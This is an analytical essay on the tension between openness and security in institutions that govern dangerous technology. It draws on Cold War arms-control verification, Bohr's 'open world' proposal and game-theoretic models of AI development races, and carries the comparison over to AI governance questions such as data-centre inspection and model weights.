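# Can Openness and Security Coexist in Institutions That Govern Powerful Technology?

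## What openness and security mean in a governing institution

States that agree to limit a dangerous technology usually assign an institution to oversee the limit: a national agency, a joint commission of the parties, or an international body with its own inspectors. The institution has to convince governments that distrust one another that everyone is keeping the rules, and it can't do that without letting outsiders see something. Openness here means letting people outside an institution see its rules, conduct, facilities or technical knowledge. Security means protection against theft, attack, espionage, misuse or the loss of a military advantage. The two conflict whenever a rival could exploit the same evidence that would reassure it.

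The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, illustrates the conflict. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which required both to destroy their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Workers at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and continued to assemble the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that the two missiles had physically similar first stages, that their canisters were about the same size and weight, and that they left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three, and their second stages differed in length by twenty centimetres.

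American inspectors needed to know whether SS-20 missiles were still leaving the factory. They could have found out by walking down the assembly line, but they would also have learned how the SS-25, then one of the most modern Soviet missiles, was put together and roughly how many the plant made. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that both sides worried about factory inspections, which could reveal the details and numbers of permitted Soviet missiles and bring Soviet spies within reach of American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The negotiators agreed to keep inspectors out of the plant and let them monitor its gates and perimeter with approved instruments. Soviet inspectors got a matching post at a rocket-motor factory in Magna, Utah. According to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the monitoring at the gates continued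 until 31 May 2001.

### What an institution can open, and to whom

At Votkinsk, the Soviet government let one rival check what left the plant but kept that rival away from the work inside, so it would be odd to call the plant either open or secret. An institution can open at least four different things, and opening one does not open the others.

An institution's rules and decisions include the text of its obligations and the process for ruling on disputes. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, had a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts to handle complaints. Its proceedings were confidential, and its agreed outcomes went only to the relevant agencies of the two countries, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform agreements on artificial intelligence.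 Yet the same treaty gave each side's inspectors short-notice visits and a round-the-clock presence at certain plants. Russian officers could therefore check containers outside an American missile plant, even though the American public could not read the minutes of meetings about those officers' complaints.

Publishing a treaty's terms does not show whether the parties follow them. Anyone can read the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Since 1987 its members have had to submit yearly declarations about laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but the convention has no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that from 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran Biopreparat, a covert weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff that stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. The West learned of it from defectors,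 starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

Inspectors in the laboratories might have closed the gap, but access to facilities does not necessarily reveal what a state is doing. When the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the convention in 2001, its ambassador objected that a cheat could still hide significant work in sites it had no duty to declare. Wasil and colleagues also report an American worry that the protocol would expose proprietary information. These complaints could both be true, which would be the worst case for any inspection scheme because inspectors would learn a great deal about honest laboratories and miss the dishonest one.

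Inspectors can also visit a facility without learning its technical secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they enter commercial plants, and the firms keep their recipes secret in part by covering equipment unrelated to the treaty. Technical knowledge can also be shared without a visit. The Federation of American Scientists records that START required each party to hand over telemetry tapes, which record the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, along with data for interpreting them. The other side's engineers could then study how a missile had performed without visiting the bureau that designed it.

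The nearest thing to a facility in artificial intelligence is a data centre full of compute, the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run models. The technical knowledge sits largely in the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement may require inspectors to enter data centres and read code, but also that nations may justifiably want to keep the weights of highly dangerous systems to themselves.

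Who can see the information matters as much as what is disclosed. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, defines transparency as openness, then describes transparent information as both not withheld from public view and freely available to all parties. The public and the parties are different audiences. The START tapes, for example, went to the other party regardless of what the public could see.

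Openness in a governing institution has two audiences, its own public and the rival states that arms control exists to convince. What a government tells its citizens mostly reaches its rivals too, but it can inform a rival without informing its citizens. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Moscow could check much of what it wanted to know by following American newspapers, public debate and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable sources on the Soviet Union. The paper is advocacy and had every reason to stress the imbalance, but it is hard to dispute that rivals can learn from what a government tells its public.

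Even full disclosure might not convince the public. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued in a 1985 study that monitoring technologies are so complex that most people will never be able to assess them, and that their link with military intelligence makes a high level of secrecy essential anyway. Citizens who want to know whether a treaty works therefore rely on independent experts, who are either inspectors employed by an international body or researchers at non-governmental organisations. The inspectors have access, but usually also a legal duty to keep sensitive observations confidential. The researchers can publish their findings immediately, but they depend almost entirely on open sources. States do not take the inspectors' independence for granted, and UNIDIR notes that some treaties let a party remove individuals, or a whole nationality, from the list of people who may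 visit.

The remaining audience is everyone, since anyone can read a published paper. The physicist Niels Bohr urged something close to this, which he called an open world, in an open letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950. The University of Copenhagen's *About the "Open World" series* summarises it as a world in which nations trust each other and share science and technology across borders. Publication is the simplest kind of openness to arrange and the only kind whose audience nobody can later restrict.

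### Verification, and what inspectors learn by accident

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule, and then judging that evidence. The gathering is called monitoring, and it can involve cameras, seismometers or people with tape measures. In a report published by the United Nations (2008), a panel of government experts placed the ultimate responsibility for the judgment on states, even where an international body does the checking.

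States can monitor a rival unilaterally, by satellite or through spies, or cooperatively, with the rival's consent, through inspections, declared data or agreed overflights. The two can overlap, since START forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them, and so even satellite monitoring depended partly on cooperation. The distinction still matters in practice. Satellites could watch missiles in fixed silos well enough, but the missiles covered by the INF Treaty were smaller and rode on mobile launchers that could move at night. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the treaty needed inspectors on the ground.

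A party that consents to inspection gives away extra information, because people who go to look at one thing see others. Inspectors who visit a base to count one type of weapon may notice a different type parked beside it. Those who check a chemical works for nerve agents will normally find ordinary chemistry, some of it commercially valuable. UNIDIR treats this as inevitable. Whatever a monitor learns beyond whether the party kept the rule is usually called collateral information. American intelligence officers were already using the word "collateral" in a 1951 report on disarmament, which tried to work out which side would gain more from such information. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting problem the transparency–security trade-off and model it formally.

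Every account sets the standard of evidence below certainty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives the standard that the United States has applied, under which a treaty is effectively verifiable if Washington is confident that it can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A treaty may meet that standard even if a country can hide three missiles among thousands. UNIDIR adds that what counts as significant depends on the weapon and on whether the parties are enemies or allies. Enemies want more proof from each other but are less willing to be observed.

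### What makes a technology powerful

Many institutions keep secrets and submit to audits without war or peace being at stake. Doing both becomes harder when the technology an institution governs has certain features.

The more power a state could gain by cheating successfully, the more evidence its rivals will want that it is not cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's account, a state that succeeds in arming secretly can demand better terms from its rivals than it could before, and rivals who foresee this may counter-arm or attack first. Higher stakes also make the host more nervous about visitors, because collateral information can shift power as well.

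Technology with both civilian and military uses adds a further difficulty. Almost everything is dual use to some degree, so the label is not very informative on its own. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces it with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a satellite that clears debris with a net looks very much like an anti-satellite weapon. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. It is high for ships, which have hundreds of uses, and low for long-range rockets, which have a few. Inspectors have to look harder when distinguishability is low, and they see more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high. Nuclear technology has low distinguishability but also fairly low integration, which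 on this theory is why states have put up with intensive nuclear inspections.

A government can withdraw inspectors' access at any time, but it cannot take back what they have already learned. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the successor to START I, in August 2022, and the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June 2023. People who had already visited still knew what they had seen. How much this matters depends on what else a thief would need. Someone who learns how a missile stage fits together still needs a factory, skilled workers and fuel, while someone who copies the weights of an AI model needs only enough compute to run it, and no inspector can confirm afterwards that every copy is gone.

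### The question

Diplomats still train on this problem. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the VCDNP, a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, describes a workshop where one of the set topics was how to run a verification system without endangering classified information or information that could help others build a bomb. The general question is whether, for a given technology and rule, there is a level and kind of disclosure that convinces rivals and is still safe for the party disclosing.

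"Kind" covers both what the party opens and to whom. "Convinces" means something like the American standard above, early warning of a violation that matters. Every visitor learns something, so "safe" means that what the rival gains is too small to make the discloser regret the deal or to tempt the rival into breaking it. Because most agreements bind both sides to equal access, each government has to ask the question as both inspector and host.

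One possible answer is that openness and security can always coexist. In a modest version of this view, patient enough designers can find a safe and convincing arrangement for any rule worth having. In a bolder version, closer to Bohr's, openness itself makes the parties safer, so there was never much conflict to resolve. In *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2012) complained that advocates of nuclear transparency tend to assert this as a truism, and argued that greater openness could in some circumstances set off an arms build-up or make nuclear use more likely.

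The opposite answer is that openness and security can never coexist, because any access that is enough to convince is also enough to do harm. The 1951 intelligence report comes close to this premise. It observes that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but raise the risk of disclosing sensitive American information. The report recommends limiting the inspections, however, and does not conclude that openness and security are incompatible.

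The remaining answer is that it depends on conditions. This answer is useful only if the conditions are specified in a way that somebody could check before knowing how a negotiation turned out, because "sometimes" fits any historical record. Votkinsk alone does not decide among the three answers. Both governments signed, and the inspectors stayed at the gates for over a decade, which looks like success. But Coe and Vaynman report that the Americans understood, when they proposed the scheme, that the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations.

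## Why openness might earn a rival's trust

Niels Bohr thought that openness would make countries safer because it would give them grounds to trust each other. He came to this view through one of the most secret projects of the Second World War. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that the British and Americans were building an atomic bomb. He pressed his ideas on both governments in private until negotiations had plainly failed. He then published long extracts from his memoranda of 1944, 1945 and 1948 in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). The extracts show how his argument changed.

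### Bohr's argument for an open world

Bohr expected the American lead to be short because the bomb project had turned out smaller than physicists anticipated and researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the explosive material. In March 1945 he predicted that any nation with great industrial resources might soon be able to obtain such weapons. He had already warned Roosevelt that a permanent threat to everyone could outweigh any temporary advantage.

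He also thought secrecy had helped to start the competition. Countries had explored atomic weapons in secret because they feared falling behind. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites his remark as a sign of how much uncertainty about Germany drove the American effort. By 1948 Bohr saw the same thing happening between the former allies. He wrote that barriers to contact had distorted facts and motives and so increased suspicion.

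Control therefore needed access, because a promise not to build bombs would mean little if a state could prepare them in secret. Bohr wrote in 1945 that safety against secret preparation would require universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones. He thought this was feasible because making the explosive material took such distinctive work that supervisors ought to be able to keep track of it, if they had a guaranteed right to inspect it. He acknowledged that governments would hardly consider such concessions unless each got a guarantee of common security in return.

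In Bohr's account, access builds trust by showing sincerity. He told Roosevelt that governments could assure themselves of each other's intentions only once they discussed what each would concede to a control scheme. The reasoning seems to be that a state that plans to cheat should be reluctant to let foreigners into its factories, so a state's willingness to admit them is some evidence of good faith. The offer itself would give a rival some evidence before inspectors gathered more.

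In his wartime memoranda, Bohr treated openness as one condition of an agreement on atomic energy. By 1948, when the United Nations talks had stalled, he wanted the United States to offer openness first and let agreement follow. It would offer to exchange information "of any kind desired" about conditions in each country. He thought the offer would help even if Moscow turned it down, because a government that refused would in effect be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause.

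Bohr would have kept little secret. In 1944 he wanted the approach to Moscow to leave the bomb's immediate military purpose unimpeded, which implies keeping some wartime secrets for a while. In 1945 he suggested that in the first talks the partners need only discuss what attitude each would take if the prospects of atomic physics, already common knowledge in outline, came true, so nobody would have had to hand over a design at that stage. He did not name any information that should stay secret in the longer term. In 1950 he wrote that any argument for keeping barriers had to be weighed against the benefits of common knowledge. A government could therefore still argue for secrecy, but he did not say which arguments should succeed.

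Bohr thought the pioneering countries were well placed to propose openness because they had valuable information to offer. But the information was valuable because others lacked it, which was also the reason to keep it secret.

A second difficulty is that outsiders cannot tell why a government refuses to let foreigners in. It might be preparing an attack, or it might be weak and afraid that visitors will learn where to hit it. Bohr's inference works only if honest governments have no good reason to refuse, and in 1946 the Soviet government had one.

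### The control plans of 1946

Neither government made the early approach that Bohr wanted. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report that Bohr left his 1944 meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but the president had mostly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a mortal crime. Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb when they met at Potsdam in July 1945. Meanwhile, Soviet intelligence was learning about the project from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

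The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, after the bomb was public knowledge. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority produced the first detailed American plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted much of it. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the United States, altered the plan heavily and presented his version in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal a few days later.

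| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Not enough alone; a UN authority would license and inspect civilian plants | A survey of Soviet resources comes first; the authority would license or inspect less dangerous work | A committee under the Security Council would oversee compliance, subject to the veto |
| Ownership | The authority would own mines, refineries and all dangerous plants | The authority would own or manage dangerous activities; private industry would mine and refine | No international control of raw materials or research |
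| Order of steps | Phased transfer, with American bombs last and no date for ending production | Survey early, American disarmament late | Ban first; states would destroy all bombs within three months |
| Release of secrets | Both sides would disclose their facilities in stages | The Soviet Union would disclose first, with little in return at that point | A second committee would organise exchanges of atomic information |

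The Acheson–Lilienthal group proposed international ownership because they did not think inspection alone would be enough. If national plants may legally handle dangerous material, inspectors have to work out what each plant's operators intend to do with it. Reserving that work for the international authority would make any national plant handling the material a violation, whatever its operators intended. The authority would also spread its own plants among several countries, so that no single state could seize most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

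The scheme still had to separate dangerous activities from safe ones. To help with this, its drafters proposed to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, a variant of the same element, which would make the fuel unusable in bombs but leave it usable in power stations. Other scientists doubted this as soon as the plan became public, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that later experience has not supported the idea. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the planners tried and failed to make civilian and military uses of the technology more distinguishable.

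The order of steps was at least as hard a problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite defect, because it required the United States to destroy its bombs before it had much reason to believe that nobody else was building any.

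Soviet officials had grounds to worry about the survey. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before Moscow could acquire a bomb. American planners also found it immensely difficult to choose targets because they knew so little about where Soviet sites were. A map of Soviet mines and atomic plants would have solved part of that problem. Full openness would have exposed an American secret too. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, far fewer than its monopoly suggested.

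That December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan was a poor trial of Bohr's idea, because the first disclosures were so one-sided. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have rescued the talks. Stalin fully backed his own bomb project after August 1945 and objected to foreign missions on Soviet soil. Many American officials saw the bomb as a diplomatic asset, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without looking like an existential threat to Moscow.

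They also warn that this is a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. The case does not show what an offer in 1944 would have achieved, but it does count against Bohr's later claim that a government would find it hard to keep refusing. Stalin refused the American terms and could still present himself as the champion of an immediate ban.

### What secrecy did to American judgement

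Bohr worried mostly about what secrecy did to relations between countries. Zaidi and Dafoe find that secrecy also damaged the American government's thinking, largely through General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves was at first responsible for building plants and gradually gained control over research, security and intelligence. He divided the project into compartments and could win arguments by pointing out what his opponents did not know.

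The most consequential argument was about how long the American monopoly would last. From November 1945 Groves usually said twenty years. He believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and that the United States and its allies could buy up most of the world's supply, but he kept the buying secret, so few people could examine his reasoning. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case properly. The public trusted Groves because he presumably knew the most secrets, and Truman believed him too, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

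Secrecy also kept the American military from knowing its own strength. In January 1946 one group of war planners assumed that the air force could use 98 bombs against 17 Soviet cities, with another 98 in reserve. Even President Truman had no clear idea of the stockpile's size, and he was visibly shocked to learn the true figure in 1947. It is hard to see how he and his generals could have judged what they would give up in a control agreement without knowing how many bombs they had.

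Fear of losing atomic secrets then weakened support for sharing them. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet atomic spies were operating in Canada and the United States. Groves may have leaked the story himself, though some historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. Public and elite support for international control fell. Truman stopped backing civilian control of atomic energy at home, and some scientists became less vocal as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their laboratory at Oak Ridge. All this happened in the weeks before the Acheson–Lilienthal report appeared. Historians disagree about how much the espionage itself changed American policy towards Moscow.

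Two pieces of evidence from the same history suggest the opposite. In August 1945, with Groves's support, the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed, and the report helped the Soviet programme. Groves cut a passage about an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission. The report was roughly the kind of technical openness Bohr wanted, although one-sided, and the Soviet Union gained from it without becoming noticeably more trusting.

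Zaidi and Dafoe also concede that secrecy sometimes helps governments cooperate. Nixon's approach to China and the Oslo Accords both relied on private contacts that a hostile public might have punished. Their complaint therefore seems to be about secrecy that shields a government's assumptions from challenge, so it is compatible with keeping a negotiation quiet.

### The Soviet openings of 1986–89

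Forty years later the Soviet government began to admit the kind of visitors Stalin had kept out. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, partly over concerns about verification. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who later described these events, worked with Soviet scientists around Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov to show that outsiders could check a test ban.

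In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's test site. By July American scientists were recording tremors in Kazakhstan, not far from the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. A seismometer close to a test site can detect smaller explosions than a distant one, and it reveals little about how a bomb works. The Soviet Union could therefore address doubts about hidden tests without giving away much else.

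The Black Sea experiment of July 1989 was riskier. American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and pointed a radiation detector at a cruise missile with a live nuclear warhead. They wanted to know whether inspectors could tell nuclear-armed missiles at sea from conventional ones, which the US Navy doubted. The detector picked up the warhead's radiation. Soviet scientists also tried their own instruments, including a neutron detector on a helicopter.

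These visits look like Bohr's theory in practice, because one side opened up before it had an agreement, and relations improved. American seismologists were in Kazakhstan more than a year before the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which rules out the simplest opposite explanation, that treaties came first and visitors followed. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they brought into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests.

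But Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985, and he wanted to reduce the military burden and improve relations with the West. The change in leadership could explain both the visits and the treaties. The American government was also slow to respond to the visits. It continued testing after the seismologists arrived, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. The US Navy still opposed inspections of its ships after the Black Sea experiment.

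The openings may have made an existing change in Soviet policy believable. They refuted the claim that Moscow would never let Americans near its most sensitive weapons, and they gave advocates of verification evidence to cite. It is much less clear that they would have earned any trust if Soviet policy had otherwise stayed the same.

The two periods also differed in how much danger openness could pose to the Soviet Union. In 1946 an inspector's map might have helped bombers to destroy the Soviet atomic programme before it produced a weapon. By 1986 the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, and a few seismometers did not endanger them. It therefore had some security before it accepted openness, which complicates the view that openness supplies security.

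### When openness reveals bad news

Bohr assumed that countries would mostly like what they saw. If a rival really is hostile, accurate information should reduce trust, and the state that receives it may arm in response. This is one way openness could produce the build-up that Acton warned about. It is often still better to know about the hostility, but openness is then valuable as a warning rather than as a source of the confidence that Bohr promised.

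Openness can also expose weakness. Americans wrongly expected their monopoly to last a long time, but that mistake may have made war less likely. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress in the late 1940s could have rallied support for a preventive attack. On that view, secrecy protected the Soviet Union when it was most vulnerable.

But hiding weakness has dangers too. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that when the Americans learned the truth in 1961, the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had forty. By 1965 the Americans had produced more than a thousand. Because Khrushchev hid how few missiles he had, the Americans prepared for a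 much larger Soviet force, and he ended up further behind.

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord raised a different problem in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999). An open society produces a great deal of information, much of it noise. In a crisis, foreign leaders may notice belligerent speeches more than quiet conciliatory signals, partly because the media find belligerence more interesting, and publicity can spoil private attempts at a settlement. This is a serious objection to Bohr's open world, where everyone can see nearly everything. It applies less to a seismometer or a gate at a missile factory, which is used to collect specific information that both sides have agreed on.

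### Knowing how far a rival has got

Even friendly disclosure might backfire if competitors learn from it that the race is close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry with simple mathematics. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and μ and chooses a level of safety s between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

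In the model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases that differ in what the teams know.

When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams has the same chance of winning. A tiny cut in safety raises a team's chance of beating its rivals in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds one.

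When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of one, so more capable teams are more careful. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to the same maximum, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The leader is therefore more careful when it is far ahead and cuts corners when a rival is close behind, even if both are very capable.

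With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster when nobody knows anything, 33 per cent when teams know only their own capability, and about 42 per cent when everything is public. With enmity and μ both reduced to 0.5, the chances are 50, 78 and 67 per cent respectively. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is still safest. Even this model, which people might cite as a case for secrecy, supports sharing information in some conditions.

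Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, and that assumption matters a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the set-up, with two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but they let luck affect the result. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]. When the parameter m, called "decisiveness", is zero, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, the state with the higher score becomes almost certain to win.

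When luck matters more, cutting corners raises the chance of winning by less. As decisiveness (m) falls, states that can see how close they are to each other quickly become more careful, while states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. Public information is therefore riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the riskier of the two when m rises above 6. They suggest that decisiveness is high when a technology builds on an existing one and everyone knows what works, and low when researchers are still searching for a method.

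They illustrate the theory with history. After Sputnik in 1957, the Americans could see that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and they hurried. In the missile race, private information and an imagined Soviet lead produced a build-up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and, on their account, avoided setting off a race. The examples help explain the mechanism, but they are weak evidence for it, because there is only one case for each combination and some of the coding is debatable. The missile race, for instance, is coded as private information even though Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, because he never backed up the boast.

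A more basic limit on applying either model to Bohr is that nobody in it can negotiate, inspect or punish. The teams learn about capabilities and then choose their level of safety once, so disclosure cannot support an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreement harder. The models also assume that disclosure reveals each side's progress. An institution might instead keep its members' progress private and reveal whether they follow safety rules, and neither result shows that this would be dangerous.

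The conclusion changes when competitors can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) was written after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development at the frontier. It models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can hold back without a regulator, because each sees what the other is doing and knows that its rival would respond if it sped up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so being able to see each other's actions does not guarantee that the firms hold back.

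Fudenberg and Koh then let firms in their model hide their internal capabilities until deployment. This makes restraint harder to sustain, especially when the delay before deployment is longer, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for firms that would stop only if their rivals stopped. When monitoring is imperfect, these firms enter a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to stop.

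News of a close race is dangerous if a competitor can only choose how fast to go, but it allows both sides to slow down if the competitor can make its own restraint depend on what it sees. The effect also depends on how hard rivals would race without the news. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once feared that announcing milestones would speed rivals up, but later decided that they would go as fast as they could regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is pausing can resume at any time, so its rival has to keep watching. A firm that opened its laboratory only once would have shown nothing about what it planned to do next.

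## Why rivals also need the rules to be stable

A government could let its rivals watch everything it does today and still fail to reassure them. They might accept that it is following the rules now but doubt that it will keep following them once it is stronger. Inspectors cannot settle that doubt, because they can only report on what has already happened.

### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon analysed this doubt in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two states should both do better by agreeing in advance to something like the outcome they expect from fighting. Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers is that states hide their own strength or misjudge each other's, and openness about military capabilities could help with that. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when a state can't convince others that it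 will keep a promise it will later have reason to break. This can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

As a simplified example, suppose A and B share something worth 100 a year for three years. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, but from next year a new technology will give A a 90 per cent chance. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything from then on.

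An even split for all three years would give each side 150. War today would give each an expected 140, which is half of 300 minus the cost, so both prefer the split. But next year A could expect 170 from fighting over the remaining 200, compared with 100 from keeping its promise to split evenly. B could expect only 10 from fighting then, so A would need to offer it only slightly more. Even if A gave B the whole 100 this year, B would end up with about 110. B therefore does better by attacking now, even though both sides would prefer the even split.

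The size of the shift matters. If A's chance of winning rose only to 60 per cent, B could expect 70 from the later years, and a generous offer this year would keep the peace. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how large a shift to expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most valuable tasks. In that collection, Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, partly because the attacker could never rehearse the strike. Karl Mueller points out there that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain that ability might still attack early.

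Openness could correct a mistaken belief about what a rival's technology can do now, but it is much less useful when the problem is a correct belief about what the rival will want to do later.

### Promises that are hard to break

Governments do sometimes make believable promises, and English public finance offers a well-known explanation. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money and often failed to repay on the agreed terms. After the revolution of 1688, the crown needed parliament's consent to tax and had less control over the courts. Lenders became far more willing to lend, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. On this account, the king's promises became more believable because he could no longer change the rules alone.

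Charles Lipson applied similar reasoning to treaties in *Reliable Partners* (2003). He argued that constitutional democracies have an advantage in making agreements because foreigners can follow their public debates, several bodies have to approve a major change, and leaders who break a promise may lose support at home. The relevant openness here is about rules and decisions. A rival that can read a parliament's debates may see a reversal coming, even without access to the country's laboratories.

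Open states also leave agreements. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Perkovich judges that Russia and Iran were complying at the time. He thinks Chinese officials would probably expect a new American administration to abandon any arrangement when it saw an advantage in doing so.

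Two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the United States ratifies a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote. Lipson's argument still holds in a weaker form. Public procedures give rivals warning even when they do not make commitments permanent, because a state that withdraws openly gives its rivals time to respond, while one that cheats does not.

### How three treaties ended

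In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, but Russia denied the accusation. Washington gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Inspections under the treaty had already ended in 2001. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have felt the military balance had moved against it since 1987, which would give it a reason to cheat or leave.

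The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory and share the images. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted some flights. US law required the administration to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal, but it gave notice without doing so. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass images to the United States. Those members kept the treaty going.

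New START limited long-range nuclear weapons until 5 February 2026, when its only permitted extension ran out. Inspections had already stopped, first because of the pandemic and then because Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped providing data, and the United States withheld its own data in response. Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits, but for the treaty's last three years each had to check the other's compliance largely with satellites and spies.

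### Selling the world shares in AGI

Proposals for AI institutions face the same problem, possibly with a much larger shift in power. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would rely on ordinary company law. One or more companies would develop AGI, probably in the United States, and investors worldwide, including rival governments, could buy shares. Any one country might hold up to 20 per cent. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

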